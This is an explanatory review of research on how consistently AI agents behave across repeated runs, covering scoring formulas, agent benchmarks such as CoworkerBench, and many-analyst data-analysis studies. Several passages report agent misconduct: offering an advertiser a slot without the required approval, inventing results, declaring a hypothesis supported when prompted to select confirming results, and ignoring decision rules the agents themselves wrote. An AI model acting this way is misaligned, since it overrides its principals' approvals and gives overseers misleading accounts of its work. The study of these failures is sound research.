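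$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

The second term is an artefact of having only K runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.20 instead of 0.

An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault, giving 0 to every task whose runs disagreed at all. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as three. The Princeton researchers corrected this in the final version of the paper after four readers pointed it out, so outcome-consistency scores from the preprint aren't comparable with current ones.

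### Comparing paths

Rabanser and colleagues score the two parts of path consistency, frequency and order, separately.

For frequency, they turn each run into a list of shares, such as 25% database queries and 75% web searches. They compare two runs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between their frequencies P and Q:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}, \qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

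Here a is a type of action, and M is the average of the two runs' frequencies. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. The frequency score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs on the same task.

The order score is based on the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. Each distance is divided by the length of the longer sequence, and the score is 1 minus the average result.

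Suppose the manager from the earlier examples wants to know how the number of active customers has changed. In the first run, the agent opens last quarter's report, queries the database, calculates the change and writes the answer. In the second, it queries the database before opening the report. In the third, it follows the first run's order but exports all the customer records instead of querying the database.

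| Pair of runs | JSD | Edits needed | Frequency score | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second (two steps swapped) | 0 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| First and third (export instead of query) | 0.25 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The order score penalises the harmless swap more than the export, although the company's privacy officer would care only about the export. Neither score reflects the contents of the agent's query. If one run counted customers over 30 days and another over 90, each would contain one database query, and the two paths would match perfectly.

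In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose giving more weight to edits late in a run. They reason that an agent often explores at first, so early differences are expected, whereas differences near the end suggest that the agent is still uncertain when it should be finishing. This weighting makes sense for an agent that searches widely and then settles on an answer, but it suits the manager's agent badly, because that agent chooses between 30 and 90 days early in the run and the rest of the run follows from that choice.

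### Comparing costs

The same request can also cost very different amounts. For each kind of resource r, such as money, time or number of calls, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs, σᵣ, by the mean, μᵣ. They then average over the set R of resources and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$C_{\text{res}}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

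They calculate consistency of resource use from successful runs, so that a run that gave up early doesn't look efficient. Their example is a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. Two such runs would score about 0.40, so an agent with a middling score can still have very unpredictable bills.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

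The Princeton study applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 26 airline requests from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it.

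The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, and robustness is how well it copes with technical faults and rephrased requests. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Comparing the two trends makes the agents look slightly worse than they are, because reliability had less room to rise than accuracy. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves only 16.7% of tasks, but its reliability is already 0.69 out of 1. Comparisons between successive models give more direct evidence. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but, according to the tracker, no more reliable on GAIA. As of late November 2026, those two and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro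 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the newest models on the tracker.

Rabanser and colleagues also report a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents repeat their types of action more closely than the order of those actions. Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' frequency scores on the tracker run from 0.77 to 0.90 and their order scores from 0.58 to 0.78. But under the published formulas, the order score can never exceed the frequency score, so only the size of the gap is informative about the agents. This is because a change in the mix of actions lowers the order score by at least as much as the frequency score, and a change in order alone lowers only the order score.

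The size of the gap also depends on how many actions each run takes, not just their order. If one run makes two searches and another makes four, their relative frequencies are identical, but the order score for the pair is 0.5. Gupta, Bhatia and Li found that their agent's runs most often diverged in the number of opening searches, which may account for part of the gap.

#### Why small models can look consistent

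Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. That is plausible, but two features of the study could produce the same pattern.

An agent can score high on consistency by failing the same tasks every time. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that small model from early 2024. Its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.83 for the much newer model. The consistency scores are close even though Claude 3 Haiku fails about as often as GPT-5.5 succeeds.

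Accuracy also sets a minimum for the score. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, its outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². The minimum is about 0.35 for both of these models, but 0 for a model with 50% accuracy. This measure therefore favours agents that are very bad or very good, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) have the same outcome consistency, 0.84. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues say that some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions probably because they fail them every time.

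The temperature setting may also have affected the results. The reasoning models in the study don't let users choose a temperature, so they ran at their default settings while the others ran at 0. This gave some of the small models an advantage unrelated to size. The advantage may have been small, since Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that temperature 0 didn't steady the total scores of their coding agents.

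Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, so the scores describe particular combinations of model and scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models and found that changing only the scaffold moved a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. A change in accuracy that large would also alter which tasks a model solves every time, so a different scaffold could well change how the models rank on consistency.

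### One hundred days at the office

The best evidence on newer models comes from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026). *CoworkerBench* gives an agent a job for one simulated working day, with email, chat, a calendar and colleagues played by other language models. Its 100 tasks cover 60 occupations. The work is technically easy, and the hard part is knowing what to tell whom, what needs approval and what to keep quiet.

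Each task has its own list of checks. There are 566 checks across all tasks, and more than a quarter concern things the agent must not do. A run passes only if it passes every check for its task. Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, most at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each task three times.

OpenAI's Astra 6.2 did best at its highest effort, solving 68.2% of tasks on an average run. Of the 94 tasks for which all three runs received a grade, it solved 47 every time, 32 on some runs and 15 never. It therefore solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time, the figures given at the start of this section. An agent with a 68.2% chance of solving each task would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% every time, so Astra 6.2 falls between the erratic agent and the steady one. A user who sees it solve a task once can't tell from that success whether it would solve the task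 every time.

In 16 of the 32 tasks that the agent solved only sometimes, a failing run did something the task prohibited. In one of these tasks, the agent works as a programming director at a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, so an advertiser needs a new slot, and the sales manager has to approve any replacement before the advertiser hears of it. The agent passed every check in one run, so the task counts as solved under pass@3. In the other two runs, it offered the advertiser a slot without approval, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer.

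More thinking does little to stop models from doing something forbidden. Across the nine models tested at two levels of effort, the higher level cut these failures by only 10%, compared with 30% for failures to do something required.

Whether the three days at the station count as consistent depends on the grader. Barres and colleagues gave five models the record of each run, without the checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. The models judged the two days with the unapproved offer 30 times in total and answered yes every time. Some described the offer and approved of it. A benchmark that relied on such judges would have recorded no failure on either day.

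The official judge, also a language model, adds little variation. When it graded the same runs three times, its verdict stayed the same for 98.1% of them. Whenever people disagreed with its verdict on a whole run, the judge had been too lenient, so the true pass^3 may be lower than 50.0%.

The 50.0% isn't an estimate for ordinary office work, because Barres et al. kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once during development. The simulated colleagues also choose many of their own words, at a temperature of 1.0, so an agent may face a more persuasive advertiser in one run than in the next. Some of the measured inconsistency will therefore come from the simulated colleagues. With 94 tasks, the 95% interval for pass^3 runs from 40.4% to 59.6%.

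### Tasks with several good answers

Neither benchmark in the Princeton study tests tasks with several acceptable answers, so the study leaves open how the measures behave on underdetermined tasks. Each GAIA question has one correct answer. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, the 26 airline requests remained from an original 50 after faulty tasks, including ambiguous and underspecified ones, were removed to make the grading fairer.

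The manager's four runs from the first section can be used to test measures of consistency. Run C reports 6,100 customers while the others report 4,200, only run B exports the customer records, and runs A and B give the opposite advice from runs C and D. This example assumes that a grader accepts all four runs, and counts only the step that fetches the data as an action. A simple measure for the product and the verdict is the share of the six possible pairs of runs that agree.

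| Measure | Score | Reason for any loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | None: every run passes |
| Path, by frequency or by order | 0.50 | Run B exports the records |
| Product: same number | 0.50 | Run C uses the 90-day rule |
| Verdict: same advice | 0.33 | Runs A and B contradict C and D |

Unlike outcome consistency, the path measures detect a difference, but they flag run B, which gave the same number and advice as run A. They treat runs A and C as identical. If the export had been harmless, as it would be with public data, the path measures would have penalised the agent for a difference that didn't matter to anyone and missed the one that affected the manager.

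Rabanser and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They recommend leaving path consistency out of the overall score for open-ended creative work, and point out that a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless. They also note that an agent with several ways to reach a solution may cope better with obstacles.

Their advice deals with the unfair penalty but not with the missed contradiction. Without the path measures, the manager's agent would have only its scores for outcome consistency, which was perfect, and cost. A customer report also isn't creative work. The privacy officer still needs to know that one run in four exported the records, which is a reason to report the path separately instead of dropping it.

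Measuring the product directly comes closer to what the manager needs. Raj and colleagues define output consistency as the average similarity k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of the n outputs:

$$U=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}k(y_i,y_j)$$

The similarity k lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses how to calculate it. With exact matching, k is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise. If ten runs return 4,200 six times and 6,100 four times, 21 of the 45 pairs match, so the score is 0.47. Exact matching would count every change of wording in a written report as a disagreement, so researchers can instead have a language model judge whether two texts mean the same thing, as Gupta and colleagues did with their product-support agent.

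The similarity measure determines which differences count. A judge that compares whole reports might rate runs A and D as nearly the same, because they share a number and a method and differ only in the last line, where one recommends spending more and the other doesn't. A manager who cares about the recommendation would have to ask the judge to compare only that. Even then, the score wouldn't show whether any run was wrong.

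## What happens when many agents analyse the same data?

When many agents analyse the same data to answer the same question, they choose different methods, and their estimates can differ even in sign. Among underdetermined tasks, data analysis has the best evidence on this inconsistency, because researchers have already measured how much human experts disagree over some of the same datasets. A single choice of method sometimes accounts for nearly all the spread in the agents' estimates. Agents with similar estimates can also draw different conclusions. In one experiment, changing the prompt raised the share of runs that supported a hypothesis from 10% to 90% but hardly changed the estimates.

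### Human analysts disagree as well

An analytic fork is a point in a data analysis where several choices are defensible. The manager's agent reaches one when it must decide whether "active" means 30 days or 90. Social scientists have studied the effect of these forks by giving the same dataset to many teams.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team had to decide, for example, whether to allow for some referees being stricter than others, and whether to adjust for differences between leagues. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine didn't. The estimated odds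 of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for light-skinned players. The spread wasn't explained by the teams' expertise, their prior beliefs or their ratings of each other's work.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The results ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one, and the teams' recorded choices explained very little of the variation.

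Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study tested several hypotheses. The teams could choose between measures of immigration and among six policy areas, so a team that looked at housing and a team that looked at pensions could both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers start with a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. Much research does begin this way, but it means that part of the spread reflects the vagueness of the hypothesis.

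The newest large study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, appeared in April 2026. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim, and 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. Most still confirmed the original study's main claim, according to *Same Data, Different Results*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law.

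All three studies compare analyses by different people. None had one team repeat the analysis twenty times with no memory of the earlier attempts, as researchers can do with an agent. The human figures therefore show how much room these tasks leave for different analyses, but they aren't a baseline for how consistent a single analyst would be.

### One prompt, ten runs

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, come closest to a pure test of repetition. They ran each combination of six models, two prompt styles and four temperature settings ten times, for 480 attempts. The task, suited to a junior analyst, was to merge a Canadian province's records of government appointments, work out who had been reappointed, calculate rates and fit a regression. The models couldn't revise their code, so they weren't agents in the full sense.

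Runs with identical settings gave different results, even at temperature 0. The regression slope varied in size and sign. Most runs found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few produced results that could have led a reader to claim one.

The estimates fell into clusters, and Cui and Alexander trace the differences mainly to how the code prepared the data. If two appointments tie for the earliest date, the sorting method determines which counts as first. Some programs kept records with no organisation named and others dropped them, which changed the sample for the regression. The prompt didn't specify how to handle either case. A reviewer who checked only the regression could find it correct in every run and not learn why the answers differed.

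### Nearly five thousand analyses

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) worked on a much larger scale. They gave each agent a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. Fixing that quantity partly answers Engzell's objection, because two agents can no longer disagree simply by measuring different effects. The agents still chose how to clean the data, which control variables to include and which statistical model to fit.

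The three datasets were the red-card data, data from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers used four models and five personas. The standard persona was a neutral prompt. Two others described the hypothesis as implausible or plausible, a fourth told the agent to search for analyses that supported it, and the most extreme added "I DONT CARE HOW".

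A separate AI auditor read the full trajectory of every run and passed 3,303 of 4,946, or 67%. It rejected runs in which the agent invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or failed to report uncertainty. The rejection rate was 21% to 23% for the three milder personas, and 53% and 57% for the two confirmation-seeking personas. Even among the approved runs on the election surveys, the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive.

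The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. Its own runs failed the audit least often, at 18%, against 26% to 48% for the other models. It may be the best analyst of the four, or it may be lenient towards work that resembles its own, and we can't tell which from the rejection rates. The auditor missed some reports that declared the hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. These made up less than 1% of analyses, and the researchers corrected them with a simple program.

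How much of this spread is run-to-run inconsistency? Let y be the result of a run and c its conditions, meaning the model and the persona. For any one dataset, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y)=\underbrace{E\left[\text{Var}(y\mid c)\right]}_{\text{between runs in the same conditions}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}\left(E[y\mid c]\right)}_{\text{between conditions}}$$

Only the first part is run-to-run inconsistency, while the second comes from changing the model or the prompt. Bertran and colleagues pool all models and personas when they plot their estimates, so the range from negative to positive includes both parts. A user who repeated one request to one model might see a narrower range.

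The persona clearly had a large effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most extreme persona than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. The auditor's screening narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

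Bertran and colleagues also tested how far a written method reduces the spread. They gave agents one human team's documented analysis from the red-card study and let them deviate where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, and the choices the team had left undocumented didn't change the conclusion. But the test covered only one method and used a famous dataset. In pilot runs, some agents had recalled the published findings from training instead of analysing the data, so memory may have contributed to the clustering.

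### Twenty runs of the same agent

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) separate the two parts of the variance. They gave the immigration question and data from Breznau and colleagues to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5). Each agent ran 20 times on an identical prompt. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, carried it out, and then had to choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable.

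The amount of work varied widely between runs of the same request. One Codex run estimated 2 statistical models and another estimated 58. For Claude Code, the number ranged from 14 to 107, with an average of 53.

The methods varied too. The researchers coded each statistical model on 174 decisions, such as which countries to include and which type of regression to fit. They then paired models from different groups (human teams, Claude Code and Codex), and none of the about 857,000 pairs matched on every decision.

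Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. This holds for the number of models estimated, but Codex's models differed less from each other than the human teams' models did. Two Codex models typically shared 70% of the decisions found in either one, compared with about 45% for two human models or two Claude Code models. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did.

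Despite the varied methods, the agents' estimates were close to the human teams' estimates in most policy areas. The average effect was practically zero for both agents, and most of their estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were most of the human teams'. The clearest exception was a scale that combined several policy areas, where both agents' estimates differed from the human teams'.

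Some of this agreement may come from the prompt, in which the agents read that an earlier study had found no general effect. The human teams also knew this, because they had begun by replicating that study. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it can't show that agents and people would have agreed without knowing the earlier result.

The verdicts were fairly consistent but not unanimous. Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs, Codex in 3 of 20, and the human teams in 8 of 72. A single Claude Code run would therefore have had a one-in-ten chance of producing the minority verdict.

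### The same estimates, the opposite verdict

The researchers then changed the prompt. In one version, the agent was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed some of the agents' methods but had no detectable effect on their average estimates or verdicts.

In another version, the agent was told to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, and so favoured the hypothesis, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from 3 to 5.

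Measures of consistency would not have detected the change. Two runs picked at random under the same prompt agree 81% of the time, whether 2 or 18 of the 20 verdicts are supportive. Claude Code was equally consistent under both prompts, even though its usual verdict reversed. If somebody pooled all 40 runs without knowing about the prompts, the verdicts would look like coin tosses, with 20 for and 20 against. By the formula above, 64% of that variance comes from the prompt and 36% from differences between runs with the same prompt.

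An agent can reach opposite verdicts from the same estimates because the verdict also depends on the agent's decision rule. For example, a run might estimate the effect of immigration on support for each of six policies and get five negative estimates, only one of them statistically significant, and one positive estimate.

| Decision rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least four of the six estimates must be negative and significant | Lack of support |
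| At least one estimate must be negative and significant | Support |
| Most estimates must be negative | Support |

Real runs used similar rules. Several of Claude Code's original plans required something like four significant results out of six. In one run under the new prompt, the agent declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the right direction.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing rules. Under the new prompt, plans without an explicit decision rule rose from 9 of 20 to 12 of 20, and at least 10 of those 12 runs declared support. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Under the original prompt, only 2 of the 9 runs without a rule declared support, so leaving out the rule wasn't enough to produce that verdict. And because 18 of the 20 runs declared support under the new prompt, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done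 so, compared with none of the 11 under the original prompt.

More tellingly, the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Some agents apparently wrote down a rule and then ignored it. To catch this, an overseer has to compare the conclusion with the plan, not just check that the plan contains a rule.

The effect may be specific to Claude Code and to one blunt instruction, which an obedient agent could hardly follow without leaning towards support. Human analysts can also reach conclusions that don't match their estimates, even without such an instruction. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the share of supportive results in each team's analysis explained only about a third of the variation in the original 73 teams' conclusions.

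### Reproducing a published result

Designing a new analysis leaves many forks open. Reproducing an old one should leave none, provided the original researchers wrote everything down. To test this, Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from an article on immigration and social policy that David Brady and Ryan Finnigan published in 2014. All the agents had the data, and they worked at one of five levels of further information:

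1. the research question only
2. a description of the statistical methods
3. the methods and the published results
4. the methods, the results and the original code
5. the complete materials, with access to the web

Each agent ran ten times at each level. An exact match required the right odds ratio and test statistic, both to three decimal places, and the right marker of statistical significance.

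With the original code, both agents reproduced everything exactly, apart from one significance marker that the article had misprinted. Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients on average, even when it was given the published results. Codex averaged 39.4% when given the methods and results, but some of its runs reproduced nearly all the values and others almost none. The researchers suggest that the successful runs had worked out how the original software, Stata, estimated and rounded its figures, while the others had used Python in an equally coherent way that gave different decimals.

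The agents did far better at reproducing the direction and significance of the coefficients. Before they saw how the regression was set up, Claude Code got both right for 68.6% of the coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. Once they had that information, both agents exceeded 91%.

The remaining differences came largely from four choices that are specified in the original analysis code but not in the article or its supplement. One was how to treat people who declined to state their household income, whom the 1996 survey coded as 999,996. An analyst might drop these people or estimate their incomes, and each option gives a different sample. Such choices could change the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000.

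The code therefore makes the agents agree by settling the choices on which they could have differed. As with a fixed seed, that agreement doesn't show that the original choices were right.

### When one choice explains the disagreement

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) traced disagreement between agents to particular choices in the analysis. They gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6, ten years of trading records for a large American stock-market fund. Each agent estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. The researchers had to isolate the agents from each other because some had found and copied other agents' work in trial runs.

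For each question, the table gives the single fork that best explains the differences between agents. R² is the share of the variance in their estimates that this fork accounts for. The spread is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates), in percent per year.

| Feature of the market | Most important fork | R² | Spread, all agents | Spread within each branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
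| Trading volume | Count dollars or shares | 0.95 | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Quoted spread | Use logarithms or plain values | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
| Price impact | Type of measure | 0.62 | 10.34 | 1.35–2.59* |
| Volatility | Use logarithms or plain values | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
| Efficiency | Keep or ignore the sign of a correlation | 0.17 | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |
| Realised spread | How to weight trades | 0.14 | 5.28 | 1.26–3.26 |

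*Leaves out one branch with six agents, whose spread was 6.98.

One fork explains 95% of the variance in the estimates for trading volume, but less than a quarter for three of the six questions. R² probably understates the fork's role for volatility, where the spread within each branch is tiny. A few extreme estimates can inflate the variance without affecting the middle half of the estimates.

Trading volume is the clearest case. Agents that counted dollars found that volume had grown by about 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it had fallen by about 4.6%. Both can be true, because the dollar value of trading can rise while fewer shares trade if the price goes up enough. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Someone who read only one report would have seen a precise, significant result and no sign that an equally careful agent had found the opposite.

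Much of the spread is between models rather than between runs of the same model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus agents used the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. On the volume question, the Codex agents' spread was only 1.7, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who repeated the task with Codex alone would have concluded that volume was falling and that there was little room for disagreement. The Codex agents' agreement is similar to the semantic collapse that coding models show on underspecified exercises.

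#### Peer review and model reports

Gao and Xiao then tried to make the 150 agents' estimates converge by having two AI reviewers criticise each report and the agents revise their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every question. Across the six questions, 28% of estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

Next, every agent read the five top-rated reports and revised again. Among agents that converged on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top-rated reports used.

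Gao and Xiao call this imitation, and the results for trading volume support them. Of the agents that had counted dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the top-rated reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, agents should have moved towards it from both sides, but most agents in each group switched to the other measure. Across all agents, the spread grew on some questions and shrank on others, because the agents still disagreed about what to measure.

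### When is the spread honest uncertainty?

A spread of results reflects real uncertainty when the analyses answer the same question, experts would defend each of them, and nothing in the task favours one. The two measures of market efficiency nearly meet these conditions. Finance researchers accept both, so if a conclusion depends on which one the agent picked, it is less secure than a single report suggests, and hiding the spread would mislead the reader.

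The disagreement over trading volume has a different cause. Volume can mean dollars traded or shares traded, and there was little uncertainty about either figure, but it was unclear which one the client wanted. It was similarly unclear which customers the manager's agent should count as active.

The spread is arbitrary when it comes from a choice that no analyst would defend. For example, if a person has two appointments on the same date, a program's sort order is no reason to treat one as the first. A written rule would remove this variation without hiding anything a reader needs to know.

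Whatever its cause, a spread of estimates isn't a probability distribution for the truth. The number of agents on each branch reflects the habits of the model. Suppose a share w of agents counts dollars and gets 6.1%, while the rest count shares and get −4.6%. The average result is

$$6.1w-4.6(1-w)=10.7w-4.6$$

The average is positive when more than 43% of the agents count dollars rather than shares. If 60% do, the average is a rise of 1.8% a year. If only 1 in 35 does, as with Codex, the average is a fall of 4.3% a year. The data are the same in both cases, and neither average is the actual rate of change in dollars or in shares.

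Agreement can mislead in the same way. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that agents reproduce much of the variation among human researchers. But agents can also miss whole methods of analysis. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the data. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, which 58% of the human teams did in an earlier study with the same design. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have steered the agents towards a trend line.

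Gao and Xiao therefore propose listing the possible analytical choices directly instead of relying on repeated runs to reveal them. One agent lists the choices that could be made in analysing a published study, another rejects the indefensible ones, and a third runs the analysis for combinations of those that remain. They tried this on ten published studies. In one, the original conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the study's own definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative.

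The list of forks can also depend on which agent writes it. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with an OpenAI model, it reached the same overall assessment for six of the ten studies. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies a similar approach to many more finance papers, but runs it only once per paper. Its researchers acknowledge they don't know how much the choices, ratings and outcomes would change if other agents repeated the work.

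## Does leaving more of a task open make agents vary more?

On average, agents vary more when a task leaves more open. Their runs produce several different solutions on some open tasks, but on many others they make the same choice every time, even when it is wrong. The number of acceptable solutions seems to matter less than how strongly the model favours one of them.

### Room to differ and the pull of a default

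The natural hypothesis is that runs differ more when more answers are acceptable. With no definition of "active", for instance, the manager's agent could reasonably count over 30, 60, 90 or 365 days, and runs may use different periods.

Given p(y | x), the distribution of an agent's solutions from the first section, the chance that two independent runs deliver the same solution is

$$A(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)^2$$

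If an agent chooses among m acceptable solutions with equal probability, its agreement A(x) is 1/m, which falls as m grows. But training can concentrate the probability on one default. For example, an agent might count over 30 days in 95% of runs, whatever other definitions are acceptable, and divide the remaining 5% evenly among them.

| Acceptable definitions of "active" | Agreement, equal probabilities | Agreement, 95% default |
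|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 90.3% |

For the agent with a default, going from two acceptable definitions to ten makes almost no difference.

Real tasks usually leave several choices open, and early choices can settle later ones. For example, an agent that has counted something over 30 days will look for last quarter's 30-day figure to compare it with. When the choices are independent, two runs are more likely to differ somewhere as the number of choices grows. If a task leaves five two-way choices open and the agent splits 60/40 on each, two runs match on all five only 4% of the time. If the agent picks the same option 99% of the time on each choice, two runs match on all five 90% of the time, but with fifty open choices they match on all of them only 37% of the time.

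### Vague requests for office work

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked for the effect in ordinary office tasks. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, ran each of 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

The study describes its five categories of task as increasingly ambiguous. A scheduling task might be to set up a 30-minute meeting with Bob at a stated time, while an ambiguous one is "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." One score uses edit distance to compare which tools two runs used and in what order. Another is the share of argument values that two runs have in common at the same step. Arguments are the details that the agent passes to a tool, such as dates and search terms.

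| Category | Tools and order | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Computation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Several tools combined | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order from run to run, but varied more in the arguments they passed to them. Both consistency scores were lowest for the ambiguous requests.

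This supports the hypothesis only weakly. Consistency doesn't fall steadily from one category to the next, and data retrieval, supposedly the least ambiguous, has the second-lowest score for arguments. The ambiguous category has only four tasks, three of which the study also classes as hard, so difficulty may explain part of the drop. Llama 3.3 also accounts for some of the drop, since it scored 0.54 for tools and order on the ambiguous requests, which implies an average of about 0.84 for the other five models.

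In Yagubyan's study, ambiguity and the choice of model each explain roughly 8% or 9% of the variance in argument consistency when measured on a common scale, so the study gives little reason to prefer clarifying a request to switching models. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying the request helps more, but bases this on comparing Cohen's d for ambiguity with η² for the choice of model, which are on different scales.

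The paper also calls the variation in arguments benign, because the variation didn't predict whether a run succeeded. But the scoring was lenient on open tasks. For the request about tomorrow's meetings, any way of looking up the calendar counted as correct. On an underdetermined task, the important differences between runs may be in the arguments. For example, the manager's agent chooses between 30 and 90 days when it sets an argument to a database query.

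Yagubyan suggests that tools are steadier than arguments because training data contain many examples of the same kind of task, all solved with the same sequence of tools but with different names, dates and search terms. The model would then learn a strong default for the procedure and a weaker one for the details. The explanation is plausible but untested, since the study didn't compare models with different training.

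### Removing goals, context or restrictions

In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues compare clear and vague versions of the same 48 tasks, because vague and clear tasks might otherwise involve different kinds of work. They made the vague versions by blurring or removing information, then ran every version three times with each of 20 combinations of model and scaffold.

The effect on agents' average performance depends on which part of the instructions is unclear. Without a clear goal, agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often than with full instructions. Without clear context, such as which data source to use, they used 66,600 more tokens per run, an increase of 62%. When restrictions were unclear or missing, compliance fell by 73.0 points, but completion hardly changed.

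Some runs went unfinished because the agents were sensibly cautious. When the goal was missing altogether, agents asked for information in 31.8% of runs. Nobody answered, and a run that stopped to wait counted as incomplete.

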